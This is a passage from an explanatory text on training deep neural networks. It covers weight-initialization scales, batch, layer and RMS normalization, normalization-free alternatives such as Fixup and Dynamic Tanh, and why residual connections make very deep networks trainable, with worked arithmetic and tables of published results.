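and the signal keeps its size if Var(w) = 2/n_in. The formula needs the mean square of the outputs and not their variance, which is an easy mistake to make because the two are equal for tanh. ReLU outputs are never negative, so they have a positive mean, and their variance is only 0.34 × Var(a). In the backward pass the ReLU's slope is 1 or 0 with equal probability, which also halves the variance of the gradient, and the condition becomes Var(w) = 2/n_out. There is no need for a compromise here. One layer's n_out is the next layer's n_in, so if every layer satisfies one condition, the mismatches in the other cancel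 out except for the ratio between the first and last widths.

### Thirty layers with five different scales

In a network of 30 ReLU layers with 256 units each, every layer multiplies the typical size of the signal by √(½ × 256) ≈ 11.3 times the standard deviation of the weights. Each layer scales the gradient by the same factor on the way back.

| Standard deviation of the weights | Factor per layer | Signal after 30 layers |
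|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (the fixed value in AlexNet) | 0.113 | 4 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| 0.0625 (Glorot and Bengio's rule) | 0.707 | 1/33,000 |
| 0.0884 (He and colleagues' rule) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 41 |
| 1 | 11.3 | 4 × 10³¹ |

The gradient for a weight is the unit's input multiplied by the gradient for its total input. If the weights are too small, the inputs shrink from the first layer to the last, while the backward gradient shrinks from the last layer to the first. Their product is therefore the same size in every layer, reduced by the full 30-layer factor. The whole network stalls together, unlike the sigmoid chains of the 1990s, where the last layers learned while the first did not. Glorot and Bengio were surprised when they first saw equal weight gradients in all layers, and then found that their formula predicted it.

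In the top row, training stalls completely. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, so adding something like 10⁻³⁰ to a weight of 0.01 doesn't change it. In the second row, a much larger learning rate could compensate briefly, but it would be far too large once the weights grew. The bottom row produces the overflow errors that *If Anyone Builds It* describes as the likely result of a beginner's first program.

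Kaiming He's team compared the rules in the second and third rows on real image classifiers. With 14 layers, the two rules gave almost the same top-1 error, 33.90 percent for the older one and 33.82 for theirs. With 22 layers, both networks trained, but theirs started improving sooner. With 30 layers, theirs trained, while the network using the older rule stalled completely, and more epochs didn't help. These results roughly match the formula, by which the older rule makes the signal 128 times too small at 14 layers, 2,000 times at 22 and 33,000 times at 30. Evidently a network can still train when the signal shrinks quite a lot.

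They also used the formula to explain an earlier failure. The VGG group at Oxford had trouble training networks with more than eight convolutional layers when the starting weights had AlexNet's fixed standard deviation of 0.01. For one of VGG's ten-layer designs, the formula gives standard deviations from 0.059 in the narrow layers to 0.021 in the wide ones. Using 0.01 throughout makes the gradient about 17,000 times too small by the time it reaches the second layer. VGG worked around the problem by training a shallower network first and using its weights to start a deeper one, which took extra time. Other groups attached extra output layers halfway up the network to add another gradient there.

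The 30-layer network trained, but its top-1 error was 38.56 percent, almost 5 points worse than the 14-layer network's. He's team saw no benefit from the extra depth and made its best networks wider instead. In early 2015, the factor of two was therefore necessary only at depths that nobody yet had a reason to use.

### Why either trick could disappoint on its own

The factor of two applies to the ReLU, and other activation functions need other factors. The lecture slides *Training Deep Models*, from the Czech Technical University in Prague, give the general recipe. They assume that total inputs follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, compute the mean square η of the activation function's output, and set Var(w) = 1/(n × η). The last two columns below come from applying the same reasoning to the gradient in a network of equally wide layers.

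| Activation function | η | Var(w) that preserves the signal | Gradient factor per layer | Gradient after 30 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear) | 1 | 1/n | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 0.5 | 2/n | 1 | 1 |
| tanh | 0.39 | 2.5/n | 1.09 | 12 |
| Sigmoid | 0.29 | 3.4/n | 0.39 | 6 × 10⁻¹³ |

With the ReLU, the same scale of starting weights preserves both the signal going forward and the gradient going back. With tanh, weights scaled to preserve the signal make the gradient grow slightly, which is tolerable. With the sigmoid, such weights still shrink the gradient by more than half at every layer, so Hochreiter's doubts about scaling were about right for sigmoids.

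ReLUs also do poorly with the starting weights used at the time. In an ordinary layered network as wide as Hochreiter's, with uniformly drawn weights of the size he used, switching from sigmoids to ReLUs would raise the fraction of the signal that survives each layer from 0.088 to about 0.33. After ten layers, only about a 70,000th of the signal would be left. The correct standard deviation for the starting weights of a ReLU with 16 inputs is 0.35, three times what he used.

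Glorot and Bengio's results show that the choice of one trick can hide the benefit of the other. They tested combinations of activation functions and starting weights in networks with five hidden layers on Shapeset. Besides sigmoid and tanh, they tried the softsign, a/(1 + |a|), which has the same range as tanh but flattens out much more slowly.

| Activation function | Customary weights | Rescaled weights |
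|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 82.61% | not tested |
| tanh | 27.15% | 15.60% |
| Softsign | 16.27% | 16.06% |

Rescaling the weights nearly halved the error with tanh but barely changed it with the softsign. The softsign did far better than tanh with the customary weights but slightly worse with the new ones, so testing only one activation function or one set of weights could mislead. These differences were much smaller on the other three datasets. On MNIST, for instance, rescaling lowered the error from 1.76 to 1.64 percent with tanh and raised it from 1.64 to 1.72 percent with the softsign. A researcher who tested the rule only on handwritten digits, the standard test of the 1990s, could reasonably have thought it a minor detail.

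ReLUs could work without their own scaling rule, though. AlexNet used them with starting weights drawn at the same standard deviation, 0.01, in every layer, and it won the 2012 ImageNet competition three years before He and colleagues published the factor of two. It was only eight layers deep, and its designers had adjusted the starting biases.

### What remains once a network has normalization layers

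Normalization achieves much of what both tricks do. A normalization layer divides the total inputs by their standard deviation, so multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the output unchanged. With normalization, every row of the 30-layer table would end with a signal of 1.

The starting scale still affects the size of the first steps. If the weights are c times larger, their gradients are c times smaller, so the relative change from a step of plain gradient descent is 1/c² as large. Starting at 0.01 instead of 0.088 makes the first steps about 78 times larger in proportion to the weights. Training partly corrects a bad scale. When the length of a weight vector has no effect on the loss, the gradient is at right angles to the vector, so each step makes the vector a little longer, which shrinks the relative size of later steps. A bad scale therefore no longer ruins training, and its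 effect is something like that of a badly chosen learning rate.

The activation function also matters less for whether a network trains at all. Most of the sigmoid's η of 0.29 comes from the constant 0.5 around which its outputs vary, since 0.5² is 0.25. Batch normalization subtracts that constant and scales up the remaining variation, which raises the gradient factor for sigmoids from 0.39 to about 1. Batch normalization also makes dead units rarer, because it centres each unit's total input over the minibatch, so at the start a ReLU is on for roughly half of the examples. The ReLU still needs little compute, but some networks now use other functions. Llama 3.1, for example, uses the more complicated SwiGLU, according to If Anyone Builds It. The starting scale matters as much as before in networks without normalization layers, where an error in it still compounds with every layer.

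## What do batch and layer normalization do, and why do they work?

Normalization layers rescale a network's signal at every training step. Nearly all modern networks use them, though researchers have disagreed about why they help so much.

### Batch normalization on four numbers

Batch normalization normalizes each unit separately, usually by acting on the unit's total input before the activation function. Suppose one unit's total inputs for a minibatch of four images are 1, 7, 9 and 15.

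1. The mean is (1 + 7 + 9 + 15) / 4 = 8.
2. The variance is (49 + 1 + 1 + 49) / 4 = 25, so the standard deviation is 5.
3. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4.
4. The layer multiplies these by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. With γ = 2 and β = 1, the results are −1.8, 0.6, 1.4 and 3.8.

A ReLU then outputs 0, 0.6, 1.4 and 3.8.

Each unit has its own γ and β, which gradient descent trains along with the weights. Without them, every total input would have mean 0 and variance 1, which would keep a sigmoid in the nearly straight middle of its curve. With γ = 5 and β = 8 the layer would return the original four numbers, so the network can still compute everything it could before. But γ and β now set the unit's mean and spread directly, whereas before, these depended on all the weights in the earlier layers.

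Backpropagation must account for how the mean and standard deviation depend on the weights. Ioffe and Szegedy explain that otherwise a gradient step can raise a unit's bias to lower the loss, and the normalization then subtracts the increase. The loss stays the same, so further steps keep raising the bias, which grows without limit. The model blew up in their first experiments, which computed the normalization outside the gradient step.

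During training, a unit's output for one image depends on the other images in the minibatch. In the example, a total input of 9 became 0.2. If the fourth image had produced 3 instead of 15, the mean would have been 5 and the standard deviation 3.2, and the same 9 would have become 1.3. This variation acts as a kind of noise, which makes it harder for the network to memorise examples. A finished classifier's answer should depend only on the image it is given, so at test time the layer uses a fixed mean and variance, averaged over many training minibatches. If these are 7 and 16, a total input of 9 always becomes 0.5.

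### Where the factor of 14 came from

Ioffe and Szegedy added batch normalization to Inception, an image classifier with 13.6 million parameters, and counted the training steps each version needed to match the original's accuracy on ImageNet.

| Version | Steps to 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original Inception | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| Batch normalization only | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
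| Batch normalization, 5 times the learning rate, other changes | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| Batch normalization, 30 times the learning rate, other changes | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

Batch normalization alone cut the number of training steps by a factor of 2.3. The other factor of six came from several changes made together: the higher learning rate, a faster decay of that rate, a weaker penalty on large weights, less distortion of the training images, and no dropout (a technique that switches off random units during training to prevent memorisation). The higher rate required normalization, because the original network's weights overflowed when Ioffe and Szegedy raised its rate fivefold. They didn't report running the original network with the rest of the changes, so some of the gain may not depend on normalization. With sigmoids in place of ReLUs, the table's third version still reached 69.8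 percent, whereas the original Inception never did better than chance.

Researchers in the 1990s already knew that networks train faster when their input data have mean 0 and variance 1. Ioffe and Szegedy reasoned that the same should apply to the inputs of later layers, which are the outputs of the layers below. The distribution of those outputs changes as the lower weights change, so each layer has to keep readjusting. They called this change internal covariate shift and presented batch normalization as a way to reduce it. They trained a small sigmoid network on MNIST and tracked the total input to a typical unit. Its distribution shifted a lot without batch normalization and stayed much steadier with it. The normalized network was also more accurate, but the experiment doesn't show whether the steadier distribution was the reason.

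### Noise after normalization

*How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2018) tested whether batch normalization helps by keeping each layer's inputs stable. The paper compared three versions of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10: a plain one, one with batch normalization, and one with batch normalization followed by random noise. The noise had a non-zero mean and a spread other than 1, and both changed at every step, so the inputs to each layer were less stable than in the plain network. The noisy network still trained much better than the plain one and almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization, which suggests that stable inputs aren't the reason batch normalization helps. The plain network didn't train at all when the same amount of noise was added.

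They also measured the shift more directly, by comparing a layer's gradient before and after an update to all the layers below it. A larger difference means the update changed the layer's task more. Batch normalization often increased this difference. In a 25-layer network without activation functions, the version without batch normalization showed almost no shift. The normalized version's two gradients were nearly uncorrelated, but it still performed far better.

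This is strong evidence against internal covariate shift as an explanation. The size of the signal may still matter, because each normalization layer rescales the noisy signal it receives, so noise can't build up from layer to layer as it can in the plain network.

Santurkar's team proposed instead that batch normalization makes the loss smoother. A large step is safe only if the gradient stays similar along the way. The team moved different distances along the gradient and recorded the loss and the new gradient. Without batch normalization, the loss varied widely, and early in training the gradient changed by almost two orders of magnitude more than with it.

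Part of the reason is simple. If the total inputs in a minibatch all rise by the same amount, or all spread out from their mean in the same proportion, the normalized values don't change. The loss therefore has no slope in those two directions. Let g be the list of gradients for one unit's m total inputs in the plain network, x̂ the list of normalized values, and σ the standard deviation. Santurkar's team proved that the squared length of the gradient with batch normalization is at most

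(γ²/σ²) × (|g|² − m × mean(g)² − (g · x̂)²/m)

Suppose g is 2, 0, 1 and 1 for the four images above. Its squared length is 6, and the two subtractions remove 4 and 0.36, leaving 1.64. If γ equals σ, the gradient is therefore about half as long as g.

The theorem compares one layer with and without normalization at a single moment, and a smaller gradient doesn't guarantee faster training. The smoothing is also not specific to batch normalization. Dividing by the average absolute value or the maximum instead of the standard deviation worked about as well. The team deliberately left out residual networks, where batch normalization was most widely used, because residual connections seem to bring similar benefits and would have confused the comparison.

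### Larger learning rates

Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Batch Normalization*, trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. With batch normalization, it trained in 165 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1. Without it, they had to lower the rate to 0.0001, and the network took about 2,400 epochs to train and was less accurate. When they trained the normalized network at 0.0001 too, its advantage disappeared, and at 0.003 its accuracy was between its results at the other two rates. They concluded that batch normalization helps mainly by permitting higher learning rates, which speed up training and add randomness that leads to solutions that work better on new images.

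To find out why the unnormalized network needed such small steps, they examined individual updates that made its loss explode. The outputs grew from layer to layer, and by layer 80 were orders of magnitude larger than in the early layers. Batch normalization resets the scale at every layer, so this growth can't compound. When they updated the means and standard deviations only every other step, high learning rates no longer worked. A single batch normalization layer at the end of the network allowed rates up to 0.03 and gave about two-thirds of the full accuracy improvement.

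The unnormalized network also began by assigning nearly every image to the same class, so the gradients from different images mostly had the same sign and added up to a large gradient. Following it corrected the network's initial bias but taught it little about the images.

Theoretical work supports the link between batch normalization and learning rates. Wei, Stokes and Schwab (2019), in *Mean-field Analysis of Batch Normalization*, calculated that batch normalization flattens the loss and used this to derive the largest workable learning rate. Arora, Li and Lyu (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization*, proved that gradient descent can approach a point where the gradient is zero even when the learning rate for the normalized weights is fixed at a constant such as 0.3. The guaranteed speed of convergence matches the best known guarantee for a carefully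 tuned rate.

In Bjorck's comparison, the unnormalized network needed a learning rate a thousand times smaller, but perhaps only because it was poorly initialized. Better initialization might have made normalization unnecessary.

### Residual blocks that start near the identity

De and Smith (2020) identified that better start in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*. With He and colleagues' starting weights and no normalization, the layers inside a residual block (the residual branch) produce an output with the same variance as the block's input. Adding the two doubles the variance, so after 50 blocks it has grown by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

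Batch normalization in a residual branch keeps the variance of the branch's output at about 1, however large its input is. Each block therefore adds about 1 to the variance of the signal, which is only about 50 by the fiftieth block. The branch in that block supplies about 2 percent of the variance of the block's output, and the rest comes from the input, which is passed on unchanged. Deeper blocks are therefore closer to the identity function, which returns its input, and the gradient travels back through them more easily.

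If this is what makes deep networks trainable, other methods should be able to produce the same effect without normalization. De and Smith's method, SkipInit, removes the normalization layers and multiplies each residual branch's output by a learned number α. They tried several starting values for α in networks with d residual blocks and tuned the learning rate for each version.

| Version | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
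|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | 93.5% | 94.7% | 94.6% |
| SkipInit, α starts at 1 | 93.0% | failed | failed |
| SkipInit, α starts at 1/√d | 93.0% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| SkipInit, α starts at 0 | 93.3% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| No α, each block's output divided by √2 | 92.4% | 88.9% | failed |

The figures are test accuracies on CIFAR-10. Dividing the sum of the input and the branch by √2 keeps the variance constant, so the signal doesn't explode, but the two still contribute equally to each block's output. Training still failed at 1,000 layers, so a stable forward signal is not enough. The blocks also have to begin close to the identity function.

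De and Smith disagree with Bjorck and colleagues about learning rates. With small minibatches, De and Smith's networks did best at about the same rate with and without batch normalization, far below the highest rate either could tolerate. The normalized network was still more accurate. Higher rates helped only with large minibatches, where batch normalization made them possible. But the two sets of results are compatible. De and Smith's 100-layer network with α = 1 failed at every rate they tried, down to about 0.001, and Bjorck and colleagues' unnormalized network needed a rate of about 0.0001. Batch normalization made up for that network's poor initialization, which a one-line change could also have fixed.

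The identity explanation is incomplete, because batch normalization also helped networks without residual connections, such as Inception and those in the noise experiment. Control of the signal's scale and a smoother loss explain those results better. De and Smith also found that moderate randomness from the minibatch improved test accuracy, which was highest when they computed the statistics over about 64 images. Batch normalization seems to help in several ways, and how much each matters depends on the network's design and the minibatch size.

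### Why language models normalize one token at a time

Batch normalization suits images better than text. Sentences differ in length, and a recurrent network with batch normalization needs separate statistics for each time step. If a test sentence is longer than every training sentence, the network has no statistics for its last steps. Ba and colleagues gave this as one reason for layer normalization. Another was that very large models, spread over many processors, may have room for only a few examples at a time. With two examples in a fully connected layer, batch normalization always turns one value into +1 and the other into −1, however far apart they were, and with one example it has no other value to compare.

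Language models pose another difficulty because they learn to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Statistics pooled over the whole text would include later tokens and so leak information about the token being predicted.

Layer normalization does the same arithmetic as batch normalization, but across the units in a layer instead of across the examples in a batch. If four units in a layer have the values 1, 7, 9 and 15 for a single token, their mean is again 8 and their standard deviation 5, so the normalized values are again −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4 before the learned scale and shift. The calculation doesn't use other examples, so it is the same in training and in use.

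Ioffe and Szegedy considered normalizing with statistics from a single example but decided against it because it discards the absolute size of the signal. If all the units in a layer respond twice as strongly to one image as to another, layer normalization removes the difference, while batch normalization keeps most of it. Language models that use layer normalization evidently work without this information.

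RMSNorm simplifies layer normalization by not subtracting the mean. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that this step was unnecessary and divided only by the root mean square, the square root of the average squared value. For the four numbers above, the root mean square is √89 ≈ 9.4, and dividing by it gives 0.11, 0.74, 0.95 and 1.59. RMSNorm was faster than layer normalization and performed about as well. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, it is now standard in language models such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

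### Before or after the block

The transformer of 2017 normalizes after each residual connection, an arrangement called post-norm. Later language models mostly normalize the input to each branch and leave the main path alone, which is called pre-norm. If F is the branch and LN is layer normalization, the two are:

- post-norm: x ← LN(x + F(x))
- pre-norm: x ← x + F(LN(x)), with one more normalization after the last block

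*On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) analysed the gradients of post-norm and pre-norm transformers at the start of training. In post-norm, the gradients near the output are large however deep the network is, and they tend to shrink towards the input. In pre-norm, the signal on the main path grows with depth, because every branch adds to it and nothing scales it down until the final normalization. That normalization divides the signal by its size, which also divides the gradients by about the square root of the number of layers, so they are smaller and similar in all layers.

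The placement of layer normalization affects how fast training can begin. On a German-to-English translation task, a post-norm transformer without warmup scored 8.45 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations (higher is better). With 4,000 steps of warmup, it scored about 34. The pre-norm version reached about 34 without warmup and in fewer epochs.

De and Smith's account of residual blocks also explains this difference, because pre-norm blocks begin close to the identity and post-norm blocks don't. Xiong's team calculated that, in the second half of a post-norm block, the main path contributes two-thirds of the sum's variance at the start of training and the branch contributes one-third. These proportions are the same in every block because the network renormalizes the sum each time. In a pre-norm network, the main path keeps growing but the branch's output doesn't, so by their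 formulas the corresponding branch supplies only 1 to 4 percent of the variance after 24 layers.

### Can networks train without normalization?

Before SkipInit, *Fixup Initialization* (Zhang, Dauphin and Ma, 2019) found that residual networks without normalization trained as stably as normalized ones, even with 10,000 layers. The method sets the last layer of each branch to zero at the start, shrinks the other starting weights according to the number of branches, and adds a few learned multipliers and shifts. In a network with 50 branches of two layers each, it multiplies the starting weights of each branch's first layer by 1/√50, or about 0.14. De and Smith later found that either the zeros or the shrinking alone was enough in the type of residual network they studied.

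They also compared the methods on ImageNet, using a 50-layer network and a single run at each learning rate. The figures are top-1 accuracies.

| Method | Minibatch of 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | 75.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Fixup | 74.8% | 74.6% | 73.0% |
| SkipInit | 74.9% | 74.6% | 70.8% |
| Fixup with dropout | 75.8% | 75.6% | 74.8% |
| SkipInit with dropout | 75.6% | 75.5% | 72.7% |

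At the usual minibatch size, good initial weights replace batch normalization almost completely, and dropout replaces its effect on memorization. Networks without batch normalization do worse with minibatches of 4,096 images, where training needs large steps. *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (2021) addressed this with adaptive gradient clipping, which limits each unit's gradient in proportion to the size of the unit's weights. One network trained this way was about as accurate as EfficientNet-B7, a leading image classifier, and trained 8.7 times faster. The largest reached 86.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a record for networks trained without extra data.

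Fixup's record on transformers is mixed. Zhang and colleagues reported state-of-the-art results in machine translation with it, but Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, found that both Fixup and SkipInit did poorly on an image transformer, even with the learning rate tuned for each. Layer normalization reached 82.3 percent on ImageNet, Fixup 77.2 and SkipInit 74.1. Their own replacement reached 82.8. It is called Dynamic Tanh, or DyT:

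output = γ × tanh(αx) + β

α is one learned number per layer, and γ and β are the same learned scale and shift as before. Zhu's team got the idea from plotting the outputs of trained normalization layers against their inputs. The points for any one token lie on a straight line, and the line is flatter for tokens with large values. Together the lines form an S-shaped curve much like tanh, which squashes the few extreme values and leaves the rest almost unchanged.

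Training diverged when the tanh was removed and α was kept, so the squashing is essential. In LLaMA language models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 200 billion tokens, DyT matched RMSNorm's average score on 15 tests, and the final training losses differed by at most 0.01. DyT also cut the training step time of the 7-billion-parameter model by 8 percent. But the best starting value of α for language models depends on their width, ranging from 0.8 in the attention layers of the smallest model to 0.2 in those of the largest. DyT did poorly as a replacement for batch normalization in older residual networks.

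Independent results are less favourable. Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, trained models with 64 million to 3.78 billion parameters on up to 118 million tokens. With 1 million tokens, DyT lowered the smallest model's loss on new text by 27 percent, because the squashing kept it from memorising the training text. With 118 million, DyT was worse at every size, by 10 to 28 percent, and two of six runs with a Llama-style design failed to train. Verma's runs had fewer than two training tokens per parameter, and language models normally have about 20, so the results don't contradict the LLaMA results, but they do suggest that DyT is more fragile than RMSNorm. Raising α narrowed the gap with 118 million tokens, so poor tuning may explain part of it.

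*Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) replaced DyT's tanh with a similar S-shaped function, the error function, and reported better results than DyT, layer normalization and RMSNorm on images, speech and DNA sequences. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) objected that DyT doesn't actively stop the signal from growing in deep networks, so too many values may end up on the flat parts of the tanh, where gradients vanish. Its alternative sets the range of the tanh from each token's own statistics, which brings back some of the computation that DyT was meant to remove.

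A trained network seems to need normalization much less than one still in training. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) started from a trained model of about GPT-2's size and replaced all 25 of its normalization layers, one after another, with division by a fixed number. After 5,000 further training steps, the loss was only 0.0087 higher, at 3.21. A model trained from scratch with a different substitute for layer normalization had a loss about 0.11 higher than that.

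## How do residual connections make very deep networks trainable?

By 2015, normalization layers and well-scaled starting weights let networks of 20 or 30 layers train reliably. Adding more layers made them worse, and residual connections fixed this.

### The degradation experiment

In their 2015 paper on residual learning, He and colleagues trained convolutional networks of 20, 32, 44 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10, with batch normalization but no residual connections. The 56-layer network made more errors than the 20-layer one on both new images and its training images. Overfitting can't be the cause, because a network that memorises its training images does well on them.

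It is odd that a 56-layer plain network had a higher training error than a 20-layer one, because the deeper network could match the shallower one by copying its 20 trained layers and using the other 36 to pass the signal on unchanged. Gradient descent didn't find this solution or one as good. On ImageNet, a 34-layer plain network likewise had a higher training error than an 18-layer one, and training for three times as many steps didn't help.

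He's team reasoned that a stack of weights and ReLUs has trouble learning to copy its input. If a block outputs x + F(x), where x is its input and F(x) is the output of its layers (the branch), it copies the input whenever the branch's weights are near zero. Adding x costs no parameters, so the comparison on ImageNet was between networks of equal size:

| Layers | Plain network, top-1 error | Residual network, top-1 error |
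|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

On CIFAR-10, the test error of residual networks fell from 8.75 percent with 20 layers to 6.43 percent with 110 layers. A 1,202-layer network reached a training error below 0.1 percent, but its test error was 7.93 percent, probably because it overfitted the 50,000 training images.

The deepest ImageNet model had 152 layers. Its top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label was not among its first five guesses, was 4.49 percent on the validation images. A combination of six residual networks reached 3.57 percent on the test images and won the 2015 ImageNet contest. The 152-layer network needed 11.3 billion multiply-adds per image, compared with 19.6 billion for VGG's 19-layer network.

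### What adding the input does to the gradient

Suppose a single number passes through three residual blocks, and the slopes of their branches are a, b and c. Each block's output changes by 1 + slope when its input changes by 1, so the gradient at the input is the gradient at the output multiplied by

(1 + a)(1 + b)(1 + c) = 1 + a + b + c + ab + ac + bc + abc

In a plain network, the factor is just abc. If all three slopes are 0.1, the plain factor is 0.001, while the residual factor is 1 + 0.3 + 0.03 + 0.001 = 1.331. The 1 comes from the route that bypasses all three branches. The table extends the example to more blocks.

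| Blocks | Plain, slopes 0.1 | Residual, slopes alternate between 0.1 and −0.1 | Residual, all slopes 0.1 | Residual, all slopes −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10⁻³ | 1.09 | 1.33 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.95 | 2.6 | 0.35 |
| 54 | 10⁻⁵⁴ | 0.76 | 172 | 0.003 |

The gradient in a residual network can still grow or shrink if the branch slopes all have the same sign, though far more slowly than in the plain network. He, Zhang and colleagues derived the general form of this gradient in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016). The signal at the end is the signal at any earlier block plus the sum of all the branch outputs in between, so the gradient at the earlier block is the final gradient times (1 + the slope of that sum). That gradient vanishes only if the slope of the sum is −1 for every example in a minibatch, which they considered unlikely.

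The 1 stays unchanged only if nothing multiplies the signal on the main path. Halving the signal at each block of a 54-block network shrinks this term to 0.5⁵⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. The same team tried several such changes in a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and counted a run as failed if its test error was above 20 percent.

| Change to the main path | Test error |
|---|---|
| None | 6.61% |
| Multiply by 0.5, and the branch by 0.5 too | 12.35% |
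| Multiply by 0.5, branch unchanged | failed |
| Learned gates that divide the signal between path and branch | 8.70% |
| Learned 1×1 convolution | 12.22% |
| Dropout of half the values | failed |

The 1×1 convolution could have learned to pass the signal on unchanged, but the network's training error was still higher, so the problem was finding that setting by gradient descent.

The 2015 design still had a ReLU on the main path, after each addition. Moving the batch normalization and the ReLU to the start of each branch removed that ReLU from the main path, much as pre-norm removes normalization from the main path in transformers. This lowered the 110-layer network's error to 6.37 percent, and a 1,001-layer network reached 4.62 percent.

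But this derivation can't fully explain the degradation experiment. The plain networks had batch normalization, and He's team measured healthy gradient sizes all the way back to the first layers. The team therefore thought vanishing gradients were unlikely to be the cause and left the question open.

### Many short paths

The eight terms in the expansion correspond to eight routes through the three blocks, because the signal can go through or around each branch. Every extra block doubles the number of routes, so 54 blocks have 2⁵⁴. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) proposed in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* that residual networks train well because the short routes carry nearly all of the gradient.

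"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" (Veit et al., 2016) sampled routes of each length through a trained 54-block network, where a route can either pass through each block's residual branch or skip it. The gradient fell roughly exponentially with the number of branches on the route. Most routes pass through 19 to 35 branches, but these carried almost no gradient. Nearly all of it came from routes with 5 to 17 branches (10 to 34 layers), which make up only 0.45 percent of all routes.

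They also deleted parts of trained networks. Removing any one layer from a 15-layer plain network reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing one block from the residual network made no noticeable difference, except at the few blocks that shrink the image. Finally, they trained a new network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks for each minibatch, so that its routes were about as long as the ones that mattered. Its error was 5.96 percent, which was not statistically different from the full network's 6.10 percent.

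A shallow network with many routes can do about as well as a deep one. In *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016), a 14-layer network with ten parallel branches in each block had an error of 6.42 percent on CIFAR-10, close to the 6.61 percent of a 110-layer residual network with the same 1.7 million parameters.

This is good evidence that long routes contribute little to training. The comparison with an ensemble, a group of separate networks that vote on the answer, is looser because the routes share weights. Training on random subsets of blocks may also reduce memorisation, as dropout does, which could hide some harm from removing the long routes.

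### Gradients that resemble noise

Batch normalization controls the size of gradients but doesn't keep the gradients from different images correlated. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* that this correlation nearly disappears in deep plain networks. In a ReLU network with batch normalization, a typical unit is on for half of the images, and it is on for both of two given images a quarter of the time. So at each layer, only half of the units that pass gradient for one image also pass it for the other. The correlation between the two images' gradients halves with every layer, falling to about 0.001 after 10 layers and 10⁻¹⁵ after 50.

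The gradients then behave like random noise. Averaging them over a minibatch mostly cancels them out, and the gradient before a step is a poor predictor of the gradient after it. In residual networks with batch normalization, the correlation between gradients falls only as 1/√L, where L is the number of layers, so it is still about 0.1 after 100 layers. Multiplying each branch's output by 0.1 raises that to 0.7. De and Smith's finding that blocks should start close to the identity function is consistent with this.

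Balduzzi's team tested the idea with a network that had no residual connections but also no shattered gradients. Each ReLU came with a mirror image, max(0, −x), and the starting weights for the two were W and −W. At the start,

W × max(0, x) − W × max(0, −x) = W × x

so the whole network is linear, and all images have the same gradient through it. It becomes nonlinear as training moves the two sets of weights apart. On CIFAR-10, such networks trained with up to 198 layers and did about as well as residual networks. An ordinary 198-layer ReLU network did worse than a purely linear model, which got 40 percent right.

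This explanation fits the degradation experiment best because it applies to networks whose gradients neither vanish nor explode. But the networks used to test it were narrow and much less accurate than the best of the time, and the theory covers only the start of training. Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease as training proceeds and didn't establish how it affects the rest of the run.

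### Smoother loss surfaces

In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) compared networks with and without residual connections by plotting the loss around each trained network. They picked two random directions in the space of weights, scaled them to the size of the network's weights, and computed the loss at many points on the resulting plane.

Li and colleagues plotted the loss surfaces of networks with and without residual connections. At 20 layers, the two kinds looked much alike, with a smooth bowl in the middle. Without residual connections, the surface was chaotic at 56 layers and worse at 110. In large regions of the 56-layer surface, the downhill direction didn't lead to the solution in the centre. With residual connections, the 110-layer network's bowl had almost the same shape as the 20-layer network's. Li and colleagues could not train a 156-layer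 network without residual connections at all, even at very low learning rates.

A plane is a tiny slice of the 56-layer network's weight space, which has about 850,000 dimensions. Li and colleagues pointed out that a bowl in the plot only means that the surface curves upwards on average. They also computed the strongest upward and downward curvature of the full loss at each plotted point, and found very little downward curvature in regions that looked like bowls. Still, the plots only describe the surface and don't identify what makes it chaotic. Making the 56-layer network several times wider also removed the chaos, even without residual connections.

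*Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities* (2017) offers the related explanation that residual connections remove many regions of slow learning by keeping units distinct and active. If two units become identical or one stops affecting the output, the loss no longer depends on some combinations of weights, and learning slows down near those weight settings.

These accounts can all be true. When each block changes the signal only slightly, short routes through the network dominate, gradients from different images stay similar, and a small change in the weights has a small effect on the loss. In 2015, He and colleagues found that the branch outputs were generally smaller than the layer outputs of plain networks, and smaller still in deeper residual networks.

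### Why the trick pays little in shallow networks

Residual connections improved the accuracy of the 18-layer ImageNet network by only 0.06 percentage points, although the network trained faster at first. With 34 layers, the gain was 3.5 points. Li and colleagues' plots also show little difference at 20 layers. A researcher who added residual connections to a 1990s network with two or three hidden layers would probably have seen too little improvement to publish.

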